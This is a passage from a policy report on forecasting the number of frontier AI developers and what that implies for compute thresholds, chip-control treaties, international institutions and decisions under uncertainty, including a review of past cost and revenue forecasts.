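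The same caution applies to Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. California enacted a law with a company-size test two months after the paper appeared, but the test is based on revenue, not research spending, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the paper influenced the law.

There is better evidence of influence on the European guidelines. The Joint Research Centre (2025) states that the work of its expert pool, which included Erben and colleagues, informed the Commission's guidance on who has to comply. This documents an influence on how officials interpret the law, but it doesn't show that they accepted any particular recommendation. The Commission has not turned the advice about the top 10 to 20 models into a new threshold. It has also cited Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the estimate describes current costs and doesn't predict how many developers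 will pay them.

SB 1047 is the clearest case of a prediction changing a bill's text. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most of its supporters meant the 10²⁶ threshold to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, which they expected to be larger. Critics predicted that as computing costs fell, the threshold would cover far more than frontier models, so legislators added a condition that a model must also cost at least $100 million to train. The critics predicted only that coverage would grow, without estimating how many models or companies it would include. The governor vetoed the bill before anyone could see whether the amendment worked.

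## Turning forecasts into international agreements and institutions

A bad threshold is harder to correct in an international agreement than in a national law, because every party has to accept the change and some will be benefiting from the mistake. The agreement's designers therefore need to be right about who can build frontier AI and how long that will remain true. Most proposals assume that a few companies in two countries will stay ahead and will keep needing enormous numbers of chips.

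### How the OECD scenarios reached the International AI Safety Report

The nearest thing to an official world forecast is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which appeared in February. Yoshua Bengio led the work with input from more than 100 specialists, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its chapter on capabilities in 2030 uses the OECD's four scenarios, each with a historical parallel:

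| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Are useful assistants that can work with computers but can't robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks with only high-level direction | Five decades of Moore's law |
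| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The report treats all four as plausible and finds little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

The OECD and the report's team influenced each other's work. The OECD worked with the team to integrate the scenarios, and the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) acknowledges contributions from five members of that team and from Bengio. A diplomat who finds the same four scenarios in both documents should therefore count them as one assessment.

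None of the four scenarios specifies how many developers there will be. The January 2025 edition listed market concentration as a systemic risk of AI. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", and its chapter on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy instead.

Some figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still bear on concentration in the AI industry. The largest training runs cost about $500 million in computing, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The report cites an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. If the leader owns 10%, the remaining chips are enough for nine equal rivals, but if it owns 40%, they are enough for only one. A negotiator would want to know which end of the range is right, but the estimate is too wide to show this.

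The report's two figures for how much the computing power used for the largest models will grow by 2030 need care because they differ. The figure is 125-fold in the summary and about 3,000-fold in the main text, which extends the current trend. At fivefold growth a year, 125-fold growth would take three years and 3,000-fold growth about five.

The other problem, which matters more for treaties, is that the report understates how quickly compute requirements could fall. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves two to six times a year, and warns that at the upper end of this range models could need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But sixfold annual gains compound to a factor of about 1,300 over four years, and a factor of 100 requires gains of only 3.2 times a year, near the middle of the range. Anyone who relied on the warning would expect a compute cap to last much longer than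 the report's own estimates allow. The report sensibly advises regulators to choose rules that can cope with rapid changes in the resources AI development requires, and the corrected figure strengthens the case for doing so.

### What the UN panel found

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued for two separate scientific assessments. A United Nations process would cover a broad range of issues over several years, and independent scientists would write a faster, more technical annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Something close to this has happened. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for a Global Dialogue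 on AI Governance, and will publish a full report in 2027.

One result of this division is that the Safety Report has the scenarios and the UN panel has the account of concentration. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) devotes a section to the finding that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models. Its evidence includes the following:

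- Single companies dominate several steps of the chip supply chain, and the three largest suppliers have over 60% of the market for access to AI models through programming interfaces.
- In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13.
- The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%.
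- Private companies produced 91% of the notable models.

These figures are better evidence that AI development is concentrated in two countries than that it is concentrated among a handful of actors. A notable model may not be a frontier model, and 107 notable models could come from ten organisations or eighty. The panel does not count frontier developers or forecast how many there will be.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds that companies stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months, although nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China. In another report, the OECD expects the structural risks to competition to grow, because a few firms control key inputs and are integrating vertically. Because the leaders change so quickly, an agreement that named today's leading companies could be out of date within a year, while one between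 the two countries would last longer. But it would govern the most advanced AI only if the two governments could control whichever of their companies was ahead at the time.

The panel also describes how concentration could harm other countries. Dominant firms can charge high prices, escape accountability and influence the rules that apply to them. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital in a few places, countries that mainly tax labour will lose revenue. A country that relies on foreign computing can be coerced by the threat of losing it. The panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

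### Would the UN's remedies deepen dependence?

Many of the panel's remedies concern access to AI. The panel suggests investing in local infrastructure and talent, giving local developers computing credits and cheaper access to models, and building national safety institutes. Because developing AI has become so expensive, countries may have to pool their money, data and energy. The panel thinks a Global Fund on AI, proposed by the UN Secretary-General, "may help".

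*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that these measures would strengthen the companies whose power the panel worries about. A country can build a domestic data centre and still run it on Nvidia chips, rent cloud services from Microsoft or Amazon and use OpenAI's models. If the fund accepts chips, models and training from the dominant firms, recipients will get more AI without more control over it. McNeil considers reducing market concentration a separate aim from spreading AI quickly, and argues that the UN is pursuing rapid spread while lamenting the concentration.

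The panel doesn't appear to have replied publicly, but its report contains a partial answer. The General Assembly told the panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, so it could hardly recommend breaking up companies. The panel also recognises the danger McNeil describes, warning that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services can lose practical control over them. It adds that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model that a country already runs on its own machines. McNeil doesn't discuss open-weight models, although they don't reduce dependence on chips.

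McNeil's argument is strongest on the fund. If the fund doubled the computing power of every country except the United States and China, and those two added none, the other countries' share of the world's computing power would rise from 10% to 18%. Worldwide capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so the doubling would equal about seven months of growth at that rate. A fund of that size could pay for hospitals' AI systems and for testing models in local languages, but it would not give its members a frontier developer or much influence over the existing ones.

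### An agency, a chip agreement and one allied project

Other proposals would take advantage of concentration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted online in July 2025) proposes four institutions that would enforce safety rules by controlling access to chips. Two of them borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

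| Institution | Model | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Licensing of other risky activities, such as rocket launches | Developers get approval before a frontier training run, and auditors check large data centres |
| International AI Agency | IAEA | It monitors whether countries regulate frontier AI properly, and promotes research and shared access |
| Secure Chips Agreement | NPT | Only countries with certified regulation can import the most advanced chips |
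| Allied public-private project | The F-35 fighter programme | The United States, its allies and Western companies train frontier models together |

Members would receive chips as a reward for joining the agreement, and the chips would also help detect cheating. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors could randomly check who holds it. Later chips might contain a lock that opens only when several parties approve a training run.

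Belfield's case for the four institutions assumes that better models will keep needing more compute, so regulators can concentrate on 5 to 10 very large companies. It also relies on the AI chip supply chain being narrower than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the international nuclear control list, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He writes that the case for all four institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved a lot, if developers could spread training over many sites, or if scaling stopped working.

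His assumption about the supply chain has proved more accurate than the one about training runs. The chip market is still extremely concentrated. But he expected the GPT-5 generation to use at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used less.

The allied project would start with a pilot and expand one chip generation at a time. If it went well, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project. Private developers could buy those chips once the project had moved on to the next generation. Companies would therefore lack the chips to train a frontier model, even though no law would ban them from doing so. Belfield describes this as a change "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

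He thinks a single project with a clear lead could take its time over safety and protect its models from foreign spies. Allies who share the costs would also want to know what the project is doing, which would make it harder for one leader to misuse the technology. He compares the project with leaving frontier AI to companies or to a single state, and ranks it first on five of seven criteria, second on security and last on feasibility. He accepts that it would concentrate power further and might suppress approaches that competing companies would have tried. His main precedent, the F-35 programme, is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

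The single merged project would include only Western developers. Belfield excludes China because of the risk of espionage, and calls a joint American–Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. The merger would turn five American developers into one, leaving four developers worldwide, including the three leading Chinese ones. China might then merge its own developers, which would leave two deeply hostile projects. In the racing models, that much hostility can cancel most of the safety gained by having fewer competitors.

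Belfield responds that an allied project would be easier to monitor than a secret national one. It would have to tell its members when a training run will start and how much compute it will use, and it could share some of that information with China. Gradual increases in investment would also make it harder to hide a second project of similar size. This could reassure China that nobody is planning a surprise, but it would not make China content to stay behind.

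The time these stages would take is also a problem. Belfield expects a decision to move to the next stage every one to two years, so three stages would take three to six years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model as good as today's best would by then require between a 27th and a 729th of the compute needed today. Countries without the newest chips could probably build such a model, even if the allies stayed ahead.

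### Caps on training compute

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the largest known run, and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

DeepSeek's figures show roughly why the limit on chips is so low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.788 million chip-hours, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 845,000 chip-hours, or about six years on sixteen chips. An unmonitored group of chips that small is therefore harmless as long as algorithms don't improve.

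If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in three years 16 chips will be able to do what 432 can do now. To keep the same protection, inspectors would then have to monitor anyone with more than about half a chip, and the cap on training would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP.

MIRI's draft deals with this by also banning research that makes AI more capable or undermines verification. This ban would probably matter more than the cap. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the 10²⁴ cap in about four years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and in under two years if it improves sixteenfold a year. If a research ban slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, it would take about 11 years.

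But the agreement's limits on research, which achieve more than its limits on chips, are much harder to verify. A handful of factories make the chips and large clusters need visible power supplies, while a few people with a modest number of computers can work on algorithms.

Verifying an agreement depends on finding nearly all the chips. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* put the world's stock at the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Someone who hid 0.1% of that would have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which could repeat the largest known training run in about six months at DeepSeek's efficiency. Concentrated manufacturing helps inspectors track new chips, but it doesn't help them locate chips that have already been sold.

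MIRI accepts that changes in how developers build AI could make the agreement less effective, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. Unlike Belfield's project, the agreement gives China a leading role, which makes it more complete in theory. It would also be much harder for both countries to carry out, because they would have to stop companies worth trillions of dollars from doing what investors are paying them to do.

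### If compute stops being scarce

Both schemes would weaken if chips ceased to be the main obstacle to building frontier AI. Caputo describes how this could happen in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Suppose that developers run short of good training data, so that larger pre-training runs stop producing much better models. The leaders get stuck at a "pretraining frontier", and the following steps bring others level with them:

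1. The leaders no longer need to buy so many of the chips that suit pre-training, so these become easier to get.
2. Chips keep improving, which makes a run large enough to reach the frontier cheaper each year.
3. Researchers leave the leading companies to start their own, because a new idea is now worth more than a larger budget.
4. Investors can no longer predict which company will make the next breakthrough, so they spread their money over many.

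An agency designed to inspect ten companies would then face a much larger and less predictable group. Caputo argues that restrictions on chip exports would achieve little and would annoy the countries whose cooperation the agency needs.

Caputo does not claim that this will happen. If AI progress stalls, an agreement will have little new to govern, and if developers overcome the shortage of data, rules based on compute will keep working. Scale could also become important again in other ways. Reasoning models use more computing power when they answer, and developers can use existing models to generate training data. If AI automates AI research, a company may even be able to generate new ideas by using more computing power. Each of these would favour the companies with the most chips.

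Computing power has stayed scarce so far, and the largest American companies are still spending heavily on it. But they use much of the new capacity to serve customers and run experiments. A treaty that limits the size of training runs would miss those uses, while one that tracks chips would cover them. Caputo's argument therefore weakens the case for compute caps more than the case for a chip registry.

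Developers behind the frontier have also matched earlier frontier models within months, even though chips did not become plentiful. An agreement can fail because developers catch up in this way, even if the top of the market stays as concentrated as Belfield expects.

Caputo suggests monitoring methods as well as companies if the industry is crowded. There are probably fewer ways to make AI more capable than companies trying them, so an agency could follow progress in each method and assess similar models in groups. It could also look for a new bottleneck, such as specialised data for biology. This approach would work only if the agency could recognise dangerous methods early, and hiring people who can do that may be harder than counting chips.

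### Agreements to slow down

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write, concludes that only coalitions of companies or countries can address many of AI's risks to society. In September 2026, the heads of several American companies began making a similar argument about the speed of AI development.

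Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

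A company can admit outside evaluators regardless of what the rest of the industry does, but coordinating the pace of AI development requires all the developers near the front to take part. If American developers halved their speed while a Chinese developer six months behind kept its pace, the Chinese developer would gain half a month every month and catch up after a year. If it depended on copying American models, it would slow down too, and the American lead would last longer.

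American companies could therefore slow down alone, but only for a while. They would also need legal protection, since an agreement between competitors to delay their products may break antitrust law. Both problems require government action, and the proposal works best if the American and Chinese governments can together control every developer within a year of the frontier. They probably can at present, but they could not if there were twenty such developers in ten countries.

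### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and NDTV Profit notes that nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

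The accord includes the five American companies that train the largest models. Six signatures are enough if only those companies matter, but the accord leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of the computing power and also build their own models. It also leaves out every foreign developer, including the Chinese companies whose open-weight models are only months behind.

Nvidia's signature could be the most useful, because developers inside and outside the accord want its chips. However, the three measures cover how a company controls its own work and don't restrict who can buy chips, so the accord doesn't use the bottleneck that Belfield's and MIRI's proposals depend on.

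The United States had announced an arrangement with China four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. The Chinese name could cover trade in chips and access to technology as easily as the danger of losing control of AI.

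A channel for two governments to communicate about AI incidents is useful under almost any forecast. If an AI system trained in one country attacks networks in the other, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation whether there are five frontier developers or fifty. A limit on training, however, would depend on the two countries keeping a large share of frontier AI development.

The dialogue leaves out the companies, whose employees know most about the models. It also leaves out the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, without which a limit on chips would be hard to enforce, and all the countries that would suffer from an accident without having a say. The UN's Geneva meeting included many of those countries, but it can't bind the two that matter most. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, questions how much power even governments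 have over the industry, and warns that decisions made in a handful of boardrooms could shape AI worldwide.

### How Chinese institutions describe the industry

Chinese officials also see a few companies and countries dominating the AI industry, but they object to that dominance more than they seek to use it. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he mentioned the shortage of chips. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, and published an action plan that favours open-source development and help for the global South.

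China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, treats the supply chain as a source of risk because some countries may use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. Western proposals would use the same concentrated supply chain for enforcement. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, for example, would make such restrictions permanent for any country without certified regulation.

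Sources also differ in which numbers they report. In July 2025, the state news agency Xinhua reported that China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large AI models, or 40%, more than any other country. According to the UN panel, China produced a third of notable models in 2025 and had 15% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Negotiators will see China as an equal if they count models, but as a distant second if they compare computing power. The capability tests, which put China six to eight months behind, are a better guide than either measure for an agreement about dangerous models.

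China and the United States have some common ground on the science. Two of the UN panel's 40 members are Chinese and two are American. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praises the panel for reaching a high degree of consensus in a short time, and describes its report as a template that the coming dialogue can expand and revise. The commentary discusses the report and doesn't offer a Chinese forecast of the industry. Still, a shared description of who has the chips and the models would give the two governments a basis for negotiation.

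China may also be better prepared than the West for a future with many developers. Caputo points out that China has run a registry of algorithms since 2021, which now includes frontier models, so its regulators are used to tracking large numbers of systems. Under a draft AI law that scholars circulated in 2023, developers would need government permission to deploy certain kinds of model. If compute stopped being the bottleneck, American export controls would lose much of their effect on China, which would already have some of the tools to supervise many developers.

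The agreements Beijing might sign depend partly on how soon Chinese leaders expect to make competitive chips. If they expect to do so within a few years, they have little reason to accept a permanent system that depends on foreign suppliers. If they expect to stay behind, they might accept limits in exchange for guaranteed access to chips, a bargain like the one Belfield offers countries that submit to inspection. But he rules out Chinese membership of the allied project and expects his chip agreement to keep China away from the cutting edge, so an agreement with Beijing would have to offer it better terms.

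## How past forecasts turned out and how policy can allow for error

Belfield based his proposals partly on forecasts that frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars each, then tens of billions. By mid-2026, the most expensive run with a public estimate had cost about half a billion dollars. Forecasts of the industry's revenue, by contrast, were far too low. Governments need to know how large such errors tend to be, what causes them, and how to write rules that still work when a forecast is wrong.

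### The claim that nobody could catch up

In April 2023, AIwire (2023) relayed parts of an Anthropic investor pitch that TechCrunch had obtained. The company wanted to raise $300 million at a $4.1 billion valuation. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Those later cycles are only beginning, so it is too early to be sure, but the claim looks doubtful. The lead changed hands within the two years it specified. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, yet by May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI as "playing catch-up". Both companies had been near the front for years, so this shows only that a close rival could overtake the leader. Chinese developers are a better test, because they should be falling permanently behind if Anthropic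 was right. CAISI's two estimates of their lag in 2026 were eight months and six months.

The claim could still come true if AI speeds up AI research enough to make a small lead permanent. Forecasters could check at the end of 2028 whether any company outside the leading group of 2026 has a model no more than six months behind the best one.

### What a training run was going to cost

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projected the cost of training the largest AI models. The compute used to train these models was doubling every 7.0 months and the computing power a dollar buys every 25.2 months, so costs doubled every 9.7 months (1/7.0 − 1/25.2 = 1/9.7). At that rate, training costs would rise from $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 to $3.6 billion in 2027 and $50 billion in 2030. Scharre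 expected companies to slow down as costs grew, so he added a version in which the doubling time gets 1.5 months longer each year. He called the 1.5 months arbitrary and described all his figures as projections, not predictions.

Two months later, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the training costs of 41 models directly. They counted electricity and the value the chips lost during each run. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, they would rise from $40 million for GPT-4 to about $1 billion at the start of 2027.

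The figures for 2025 and 2026 below follow from the assumptions in the two papers:

| Cost of the most expensive final run | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre, constant growth | $650 million | $1.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Scharre, slowing growth | $360 million | $620 million | $1 billion |
| Cottier and colleagues | $310 million | $740 million | $1 billion |
| Highest public estimate | $490 million | About the same | – |

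Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million, based on about 246 million chip-hours at roughly $2 each. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost had grown about tenfold since GPT-4. That is 2.0 times a year over three years and four months, which is the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' interval. Costs kept up with most of the projections until mid-2025 and then stopped rising, at least in public data. Scharre's projection with slowing growth came closest, though its assumption was arbitrary and may have been right by luck.

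Amodei had forecast much faster growth. Cottier and colleagues cite his claim that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the following two years. No public estimate of a training run's cost comes near $10 billion.

### Who could afford one

Both papers concluded that only very well-funded organisations would be able to train frontier models. Scharre expected an oligopoly and wrote that start-ups did not have the money to compete.

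xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, was a counterexample within two years. It trained the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP and then the most expensive one on record. But it didn't become an independent leader. Epoch AI thinks it was probably fifth in computing power in 2025. It merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and Anthropic has since signed an agreement to use capacity in Colossus 1 and 2, the data centres built for xAI. So a start-up could enter if its founder could raise billions, which is compatible with an oligopoly.

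Scharre also thought private companies could spend at most tens of billions of dollars a year on training, because the largest ones were then investing that much in total. Amazon's capital spending was $59 billion in 2022, and it plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. Companies' past spending was a poor guide to what they would spend once they expected large profits from AI.

The cost of the final run also turned out to be a small part of the barrier to entry. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, twice as fast as the cost of the most expensive known run. Much of the money pays for serving customers and running experiments. Cottier and colleagues allowed for experiments but assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to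 4 times the compute of its final run. Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI in 2024 implies about ten times, although it includes research that never led to a release. The 2024 papers were right that few companies could pay, but they underestimated those companies' costs beyond the final run.

Scharre was too pessimistic about followers. He expected developers without access to better chips to trail the frontier by two to three years, even if export controls worked perfectly. He used Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, which is probably too low for followers.

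### Revenue and capital spending

Revenue forecasts were mostly too low. Fortune and The Information reported Anthropic's and OpenAI's own revenue forecasts. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the companies' actual revenue and calls its acceleration in 2026 "simply astonishing". It tentatively attributes the acceleration to AI coding agents becoming good enough for everyday work around the end of 2025.

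Financial analysts made the same kind of error about capital spending. Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* describes their forecasts for 2024 and 2025, and Morningstar gives their August 2025 forecasts for the following year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) suggests that spending keeps rising because AI use grows faster than computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) contains a much more accurate forecast, but it was made only weeks ahead.

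| Forecast | Made | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | August 2025 | Up to $26 billion in 2026, $70 billion in 2028 | $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together | Undated | $85 billion in 2027 | Annualised rate of $105 billion by August 2026 |
| Growth in large technology companies' capital spending | Start of 2024 and of 2025 | About 20% each year | Over 50% each year |
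| Increase in capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 | August 2025 | About $50 billion | Roughly $300 billion, on current plans |
| Capital spending of large technology companies, first quarter of 2026 | February 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion |

In January 2026, Goldman Sachs expected spending to exceed other analysts' estimates but to start growing more slowly, according to Fortune (2026). Spending did exceed the estimates, but the companies' plans imply growth of around 70%, about the same as in late 2025.

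Epoch AI extended both companies' revenue trends and expected Anthropic to overtake OpenAI in August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. Figures from You and Bye suggest that the two were about level at the end of March. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026), and TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* confirms the change of leader. Anthropic therefore overtook OpenAI a few months earlier than forecast, but within the interval. Epoch's alternative forecast, which gave more weight to Anthropic's recent slowdown, was less accurate, predicting December. The exact date means little because the two companies count revenue differently.

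Forecasts have also been too high. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a New York Times headline in which Amodei said that Anthropic could grow 80-fold in 2026. Revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, and tripling every quarter for a year gives a factor of 81. By the third quarter, growth had slowed to about 50%.

### Why the forecasts missed

In May 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest models was growing four to five times a year and expected this to continue unless new bottlenecks appeared. At fourfold annual growth from Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the largest model in July 2025 would have used 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. The trend then broke. Another year of the same growth would have produced a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and no known model comes close.

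Small differences in a growth rate also compound. Epoch calculated that the data available before GPT-3 supported growth rates between 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, which give a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the end of 2023. By contrast, Scharre points out that if a forecast gets the starting cost wrong by a factor of two, the error is still only a factor of two years later.

Some forecasts are hard to check because developers stopped disclosing the relevant quantities. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost about $130 million at the low end of all three ranges and $1.2 billion at the high end, which would make Amodei's forecast of a billion-dollar run in 2024 correct. Both extremes are unlikely, but nobody outside OpenAI can rule them out.

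Forecasts based on pre-training trends became less useful when developers shifted towards post-training to gain capability. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Reinforcement learning, which usually follows pre-training, rewards a model for reaching set goals. GPT-5 also reflected the shift towards post-training.

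Part of Scharre's report estimates how many developers could cross the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls that threshold the first "living example" of its kind, but the threshold ended when President Trump revoked the order. Even an accurate forecast of how many developers a rule will cover is of little use if the rule is revoked.

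**Some forecasters have a stake in the result.** When Anthropic needed money to become one of the leading AI companies, it told investors that the leaders would be impossible to catch. But a financial interest doesn't always push a forecast upwards. Anthropic's revenue forecast of 2025 was too low, perhaps because a company that is raising money also wants to beat its targets. Research groups can have interests too. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, supported Scharre's report, which recommends regulation. Knowing who funded a forecast doesn't show which way it is wrong, so readers have to check its assumptions.

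### Forecasts that change the industry

A forecast of the AI industry can influence investors, developers and governments, and so change the outcome it predicts. Suppose investors come to believe that only three companies will survive. If they all back the three leaders, no other company can pay for a training run, and the forecast comes true because investors believed it. If each investor instead backs a different company, hoping it will be one of the three, the industry may have eight well-funded developers for several years, and the forecast will look wrong until the money runs out.

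Revenue forecasts probably have a larger effect, because developers buy computing power years before they have earned the money for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that the largest developers are planning data centres that cost far more than their current profits. Lenders and cloud companies pay for these because they expect revenue to keep growing. Developers use the computing power to build better models, which bring in more revenue. This loop, which You and Bye describe, also works in reverse, since a widely believed forecast of slow growth could cut the funding that fast growth needs.

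If a forecast that dangerous models will be widely available by 2028 leads a government to prevent this, the forecast will look like a false alarm. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating their policy assumptions, as Scharre did for export controls, and by giving a second figure for what happens if governments act. Evaluators can then score the figure whose conditions were met.

### Choosing a policy without a reliable forecast

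Some measures are worthwhile however many developers there are. Gahntz's list of measures that work in all or most of his scenarios includes using government purchasing to support alternative suppliers and attaching conditions about market structure to public spending on AI. The Government Office for Science identified three low-regret areas in its first set of scenarios: reducing bias in models, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international collaboration. A government can do the first two by itself, but the third is more of an aim than a measure because it depends on other governments agreeing.

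No-regret measures don't settle the expensive decisions. Suppose a government is setting up an office to supervise frontier developers. A small office can supervise about five and a large one about forty. The table shows the yearly net benefit in millions of pounds, compared with having no office at all:

| | 3 developers | 10 developers | 40 developers | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
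| Small office | 100 | 60 | −100 | 68 |
| Large office | 60 | 70 | 80 | 65 |

All of the numbers are invented. In the last case, the small office does harm because businesses trust a supervisor that misses most of the models.

Expected value multiplies each benefit by its probability and adds up the results. It favours the small office, 68 to 65. Minimax regret ignores the probabilities. For each future, it measures how much worse a policy does than the best available one, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest:

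| Regret | 3 developers | 10 developers | 40 developers | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small office | 0 | 10 | 180 | 180 |
| Large office | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Minimax regret therefore favours the large office. (The large office is also a no-regret policy in the usual sense, even though the government would regret its size if there were only three developers.)

The expected-value result depends on small differences in probability. If the chance of 40 developers rises from 10% to 12%, and the other two futures keep their two-to-one ratio, expected value also favours the large office. No forecast of the AI industry is accurate enough to tell 10% from 12%. The minimax-regret result depends instead on which futures officials include. If they leave out the 40-developer future as far-fetched, minimax regret favours the small office, and if they add an even more extreme future, that future could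 decide the result by itself. Minimax regret is probably the better guide when one mistake would be irreversible and the probabilities are guesses.

A third option does better on both tests. The government starts with the small office but spends £5 million a year on preparing to expand it, for example by training reserve staff. If this gives benefits of 95, 65 and 50, the expected value is 81.5 and the largest regret is 30. But these figures hold only if the office can grow quickly. If hiring is so slow that the benefit with 40 developers falls to −80, the expected value drops to 68.5 and the largest regret rises to 160.

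### Rules that adjust to what happens

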